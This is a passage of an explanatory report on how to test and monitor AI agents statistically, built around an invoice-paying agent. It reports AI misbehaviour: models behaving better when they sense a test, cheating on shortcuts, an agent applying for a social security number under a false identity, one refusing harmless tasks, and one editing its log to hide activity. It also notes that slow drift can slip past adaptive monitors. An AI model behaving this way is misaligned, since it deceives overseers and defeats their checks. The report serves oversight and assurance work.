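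The 43 percent figure may include cases where the model's choice was worse than it would have been in real use, or harmless, as well as cases where it was better. Cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit. Cheema also finds the wording unclear about how common the awareness is.

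A model's output does not reliably show what the model has noticed. Opus 5 voiced suspicions of a test less often than several other recent models, but Anthropic found from its internal states that it was sometimes aware of a grader it didn't mention. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5, an earlier model, reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

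A small experiment suggests that the effect may be growing. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a programming task with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The models were also told about the test, and they may behave differently when they only guess that they are being tested.

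If the invoice agent made errors five times as often in use as in tests, a tested bound of 1 in 10,000 would allow up to 1 in 2,000 in use, or about 60 wrong amounts a year instead of 12 or 13. The company can check for this by running the same invoices with and without a line that describes them as a test. If the error rates differ, the result without the line is the better guide to errors in use, though the agent may still infer that it is being tested. Real past invoices in the normal mailbox format contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones from a "Test Supplier Ltd".

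### Lessons from the 2026 joint testing exercise

Government institutes from nine members of an international network tried to test agents consistently for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that they ran two models through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, mainly to find out what goes wrong with the tests themselves.

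The first model passed 46 percent of tasks on average and the second 23 percent. The share of harmful outcomes was lower than the failure rate suggests, because a task also counted as a failure if the agent refused harmless work or, in some tasks, couldn't operate the tools. Technical failures also hide risk, since an agent can't complete a fraudulent payment if it can't complete any payment. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks.

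Each combination of model and language had only one run per task. With 156 independent tasks, a pass rate of 46 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 38 to 54 percent, so most small differences between languages could be due to chance. Seah and colleagues note that a gap of 2 percentage points amounts to about three tasks, and they gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

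Human reviewers disagreed with the two judge models on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and language. The judges were usually more lenient, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than the reviewers. The lenient errors included treating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless, and passing an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People also disagreed with one another, for instance on whether sending personal data to a doctor without anonymising it was safe. The institutes recommend agreeing on what counts as a pass for each ambiguous task before testing starts, and trying out the judge's instructions too.

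Unrealistic tools also caused problems. A simulated GitHub search tool rejected queries that the real site accepts, and agents kept submitting them. Some agents recognised the simulation, but this didn't always make them more careful. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while calling the task an exercise and advising the user to act responsibly in reality. An agent's awareness that it is being tested can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of harm.

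South Korea's institute repeated the tests on one model at temperatures from 0 to 1, five times at each setting, and found no significant difference in safety. This is further evidence that a company shouldn't count a low temperature as a safeguard.

The exercise also showed the value of reading the whole run. An agent's reasoning can reveal an unsafe plan that happened to fail, while a check of only the final outcome would record the run as a success.

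### What to demand in an assurance report

An assurance report should let a reader repeat the calculation and judge whether it applies to the planned use. At a minimum, it should contain:

- the harmful action, the target rate and the rule for passing, all fixed before the test
- the exact model, prompt, tools and settings, and which safeguards were on
- the numbers of runs, different inputs and attempts per scenario
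- every failure, including those in runs that the testers excluded or that led to a fix
- the interval, its confidence level and how the testers handled linked runs
- any prior beliefs or forecasts behind the claim, with the evidence for them
- the source of the test tasks, how they differ from real ones, and how often the agent failed for technical reasons
- what the attackers knew, and whether they could refine their attacks on this version
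- how the judge decided, with its error rates in both directions on a sample that people checked
- any evidence that the agent recognised the test, and how much that changed its behaviour

A supportable claim about the invoice agent might be that it submitted no wrong amounts in 30,000 runs, each on a different past invoice, with a named model and prompt, and that a script checked every payment. This result would put its error rate on honest invoices from the same suppliers below 1 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. The claim wouldn't cover forged invoices, new suppliers or the next version of the model.

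## Keeping the estimate valid in operation

A claim of fewer than one wrong amount in 10,000 runs applies only to the version of the agent and the mix of tasks that were tested. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a method for retesting agents after changes, defines an agent by its prompt, tools, language model and the software that runs its loop. If any of these changes, the old test results describe a different agent.

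The company may not know that something has changed. Bhardwaj imagines a support agent that routes 93 percent of tickets correctly on Monday but only 71 percent on Wednesday, because the provider updated the model without telling anyone.

### What to retest after a change

| Change | What it can alter | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Every probability in the threat register | All claims about behaviour, including the attack tests, and any monitor that uses the same model |
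| Prompt | The same probabilities | A fresh sample of ordinary invoices, and the attack scenarios |
| Tool | What the agent can do, and which outsiders' text it reads | The hard limits, tasks that use the tool, and injections through its results |
| Permission | The harm a mistake can do, even at the same error rate | The whole register, starting with the worst case |
| Mix of tasks | The average error rate, even if the rate for each kind of task stays the same | Any new kinds of task |

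Claims that hold no matter what the agent does remain valid when the model or prompt changes, so the company doesn't need to recheck the payment service's account lookup. A new tool can invalidate these claims, though, if it lets money leave by a route that the lookup doesn't cover.

A change in the mix of tasks is easy to miss because nobody has changed the agent. Suppose the agent gets 1 in 100,000 domestic invoices wrong and 1 in 1,000 foreign ones. With 5 percent foreign invoices, the overall error rate is about 1 in 17,000, which meets the target. If the company expands and the foreign share reaches 20 percent, the rate rises to about 1 in 4,800, which misses the target.

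A small nightly test would probably miss such a rise. Even if the error rate rose to 1 in 1,000, a test of 100 known invoices would have only a 10 percent chance of showing a mistake. Bhardwaj suggests also comparing how the agent works, such as which tools it calls. In experiments, this comparison had an 86 percent chance of detecting changes that pass-or-fail results never detected. It shows only that the agent behaves differently, so the company still has to find out whether the agent makes more mistakes.

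### Why a daily check gives too many false alarms

Real invoices supply 500 new runs every working day. The company could calculate a one-sided 95 percent interval each evening from all the runs so far, and raise an alarm if the whole interval lies above 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of a false alarm on any one evening is at most 5 percent. But because the company repeats the test every evening, the probability of at least one false alarm over 60 working days is about 16 percent.

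This is a familiar problem for companies that compare two versions of a website. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, note that with 10,000 observations, repeated checking can more than double the rate of false positives. Someone who keeps checking until a result is significant will eventually find one, even if the versions are identical.

Repeated checks can also make an agent look safer than it is. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a team that watches a reliability dashboard and releases its agent as soon as the number looks good. An interval designed for a fixed number of runs doesn't account for the team deciding when to stop based on the results.

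### A sequential test for the invoice agent

Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that lets the tester check after every observation. It compares two possible failure rates. For the invoice agent, these could be the target, $p_0$ = 1 in 10,000, and a tenfold rise, $p_1$ = 1 in 1,000. The company starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each run:

$$\text{wrong amount: } \times\frac{p_1}{p_0} = 10, \qquad \text{correct amount: } \times\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \approx 0.9991$$

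The company raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. At the target rate, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because its expected value after the next run equals its present value. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent, however often the company checks the score.

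The test takes longer to detect deterioration that follows a long good period. After 30,000 correct payments, the score is about two trillionths, and if errors then rose tenfold, it would take about 44 working days to reach 20. The usual remedy, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, is to never let the score fall below 1.

With that rule, the first wrong amount raises the score from 1 to 10. If the next 1,000 payments are correct, the score falls to 4.1, and a second wrong amount then raises it to 41 and triggers the alarm. In general, two errors within about 1,800 runs, or three and a half working days, are enough to trigger it.

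| True error rate | Average runs until an alarm | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,200 | 4.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 70,000 | 141 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1.5 million | About 2,900, or nearly 12 years |

The company would therefore detect a tenfold rise in four or five working days on average, after about two wrong payments. But the chance of ever having a false alarm would no longer be limited to 5 percent, and an agent exactly at the target would trigger one about every seven months.

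These delays are accurate only if the company learns of each error immediately. A supplier will probably report an underpayment, but may keep quiet about an overpayment. If a clerk finds errors by rechecking 50 random payments a day, checking 2,200 runs takes nearly nine weeks. An automatic comparison with purchase orders would be much faster. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) examines this problem in systems that make risk decisions, where the true outcome may not be known until long after the decision.

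An alarm can have several causes, including a new model, different invoices or a changed tool. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends that after a change in behaviour, operators suspend the old guarantees if necessary and rebuild them under the new conditions. The invoice company could have clerks handle payments in the meantime.

### Confidence sequences

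The alarm doesn't show how low the error rate is. For that, the company can use a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after each run. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, require all the intervals to contain the true value together, with a stated probability:

$$\Pr(\theta \in C_t \ \text{for every } t) \ge 1-\alpha$$

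Here $\theta$ is the true failure rate and $C_t$ is the interval after $t$ runs. The company can check the interval at any time and stop for any reason. This flexibility requires a wider interval, though Howard and colleagues keep it to less than twice the usual width over a very large range of sample sizes.

The choice of formula matters a great deal when failures are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple one whose margin of error after $n$ runs is

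$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log\big(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

At 95 percent confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the margin after 30,000 runs is about one percentage point, which is 100 times the invoice agent's target. The company would need about 350 million clean runs to reduce the margin to 1 in 10,000. The margin is this wide because the formula also has to work for failure rates near 50 percent, where results vary much more.

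Bhardwaj and colleagues use a betting score like Wald's, which suits rare failures better. To show that the agent meets its target, the company could bet that the true rate is 1 in 50,000. Each correct payment multiplies the score by about 1.00008, and each wrong one divides it by five. The score reaches 20 after 37,400 correct payments, plus 20,100 more for each wrong one. That is about a quarter more than a fixed-size test needs, but the company can check the score every day and doesn't have to decide in advance how many errors to allow.

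A poor choice of bet makes the test slower but not less valid. If the company bet on a rate of 1 in 11,000, it would need about 330,000 clean runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest spreading the stake over several bets when nobody knows the true rate. They also simulated 8,000 sequences of runs from a system exactly at its limit, and at most 4.7 percent wrongly passed with any of the bets.

The guarantee doesn't require the runs to be independent, but it does require that an agent which misses the target has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on every run, given everything that has happened before. An agent that is reliable on most days and terrible on a few could break this condition.

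A system also keeps its certificate permanently once its score reaches 20, because the guarantee concerns whether the score ever reaches 20. In one check, the software kept a system's certificate through 340 consecutive failures. A company that relied on the certificate alone would miss a later decline, so it needs the alarm as well.

### AgentGuard and baselines that move

Other methods track the agent's steps as well as its errors. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that keeps learning while the agent works. It records each tool call as a move between developer-defined states and uses these moves to update a Markov decision process, a model that separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result of that action. A program called Storm then calculates quantities such as the probability of success or the expected number of steps, and the monitor can alert a person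 if one crosses a threshold. ProbGuard, by contrast, doesn't update its probabilities during use.

Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs. The model might show that after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75 percent of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25 percent. A sharp rise in the expected number of steps could mean that the agent is stuck in a loop. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measurements of how often it catches failures. Developers also have to define the states by hand, and repeated calculations could become slow for complex agents.

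For the invoice company, such a monitor would be more useful for common events than for rare ones. If the agent normally flags 25 invoices a day and suddenly flags 10, the company could notice within a day or two. But estimating a 1 in 10,000 error rate would still take tens of thousands of runs.

A model that keeps learning can also come to treat bad behaviour as normal. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested charts that raise an alarm when a measurement leaves its usual range. In a simulation of five agents sharing information about a changing world, a range fixed at the start produced repeated false alarms as the agents learned. A range based on the latest 200 steps avoided most of them and caught an agent that turned hostile over 10 steps. When the agent turned hostile over 800 steps, the range shifted along with its behaviour, and the measurements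 mostly stayed inside.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate change and catch every slow attack. The invoice company can avoid much of this difficulty because its error target can stay fixed. If it compared each month only with the one before, a steady 10 percent monthly rise in errors might never look unusual, yet errors would increase almost tenfold in two years.

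Sequential tests can also work within a single run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which scores the agent's work after each step and flags runs that seem likely to fail. It limits the chance of ever flagging a run that would have succeeded, whatever the run's length. In practice, it has to estimate typical scores from past runs, which weakens the guarantee, and the company also has to recalibrate these estimates after a change.

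### Widening access in stages

In a staged rollout, the agent gets more freedom as clean runs accumulate. The invoice agent could process every invoice from the first day while clerks check the payments it may not yet make alone. Using the betting score, with each bet at a fifth of the limit, the stages might be:

| What the agent may pay without a clerk | Total clean runs needed to move on | Error rate they support |
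|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 370 | Below 1 in 100 |
| A random tenth of invoices | 3,700 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| All invoices within the payment cap | 37,400 | Below 1 in 10,000 |

The second stage would take about seven working days and include some 330 unsupervised payments. Even at an error rate of 1 in 100, only about three would be wrong. The company has to choose the invoices at random, because it would learn little about how the agent handles other suppliers if the agent paid only small, familiar ones. It also has to keep checking payment amounts after the agent pays, or it can't count the run as error-free.

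Bhardwaj's deployment checks can return pass, fail or inconclusive, because the evidence may be too weak for a decision either way. If an agent needs an 85 percent success rate and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the interval extends from about 79 to 96 percent, so the result is inconclusive. With the same 90 percent success rate over 200 runs, the agent passes. A company under pressure to launch may be tempted to treat an inconclusive result as a pass.

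The main weakness of a staged rollout is that a quiet period provides little evidence about attacks. If the usual 200 forgeries a year arrive evenly, the agent will receive only about 60 during the 75 working days of the rollout. Even if it refused all of them, the result would support an upper bound of only 5 percent on the failure rate per forgery, which is five times the rate assumed in the threat register.

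Fraudsters also have a reason to wait until the agent can pay larger sums on its own. Others may act early without causing a visible failure, by poisoning any notes the agent keeps. The company should therefore send its own test forgeries at each stage and count them separately. If the agent refused all of 300 different test forgeries, that would support an acceptance rate below 1 in 100, but only for forgeries of that kind.

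### What to log

When the agent pays a wrong amount, an investigator may not be able to make it happen again, so the log has to contain everything the agent had in front of it. For each run, the company should record:

- the complete input to the model at every step, including the prompt, the email and any stored notes
- the exact model version, temperature, seed and other sampling settings
- every output and tool call, and each tool's result exactly as the agent received it
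- the versions of the tools, permissions and payment rules in force
- every monitor's decision, score and threshold, and what any human reviewer saw and decided
- the final outcome, and when the company learned of it

A summary written afterwards isn't enough, because it may leave out an important sentence. The order of events also matters. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing failed runs, divides each step into the agent's thought, its action and the result, and keeps the steps in order.

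Monitor decisions need a third category besides "allowed" and "blocked". If a monitor crashes before reaching a verdict, Bhardwaj and colleagues record the action as unevaluated. Counting it as safe would overstate the agent's reliability, and counting it as a violation would understate it.

The agent's actions pass through the harness, the software that runs its loop, so the Frontier Model Forum considers the harness a natural place for logging. The agent must not be able to change the log, since an agent in the AISI incident edited its earlier activity to look harmless. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses a record that software can only add to and that reveals tampering. The log will contain suppliers' bank details, so it needs its own column in the access control matrix.

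### What replay can establish

Replay means giving the model a recorded input again. If an agent pays the wrong amount on an invoice, an investigator can use the same model version to start just before the payment and sample the next action 1,000 times. If the agent chooses the wrong amount in 200 of those samples, the error was not rare, and similar invoices are likely to cause more.

The investigator can then change one thing, such as removing a sentence from the email. If that reduces the count from 200 to 50, the sentence makes the error more likely and would account for about three quarters of the wrong payments across many such runs. But nobody can tell whether the sentence caused this particular wrong payment, since the agent sometimes makes the same error without it.

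Even if all 1,000 replays are correct, the agent may fail again. The original failure may have been a rare outcome, or it may have depended on something the log didn't record, such as the state of the server's cache or an unannounced model update.

Replaying a whole run is harder than replaying one step. If the agent makes a different tool call the second time, the log contains no result for it. The investigator then needs a simulated mailbox or supplier register, which may not behave like the real one.

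Some methods try to find the decisive step automatically. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes methods that use annotated records of past failures. *From Anomalies to Failures* estimates how much repairing a suspected step would have helped, and treats that estimate as evidence about the cause. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence, because its output doesn't reliably show what influenced it.

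The company can also test a new monitor on old logs without running the agent again. This shows which past actions the monitor would have blocked, but not what the agent would have done next.
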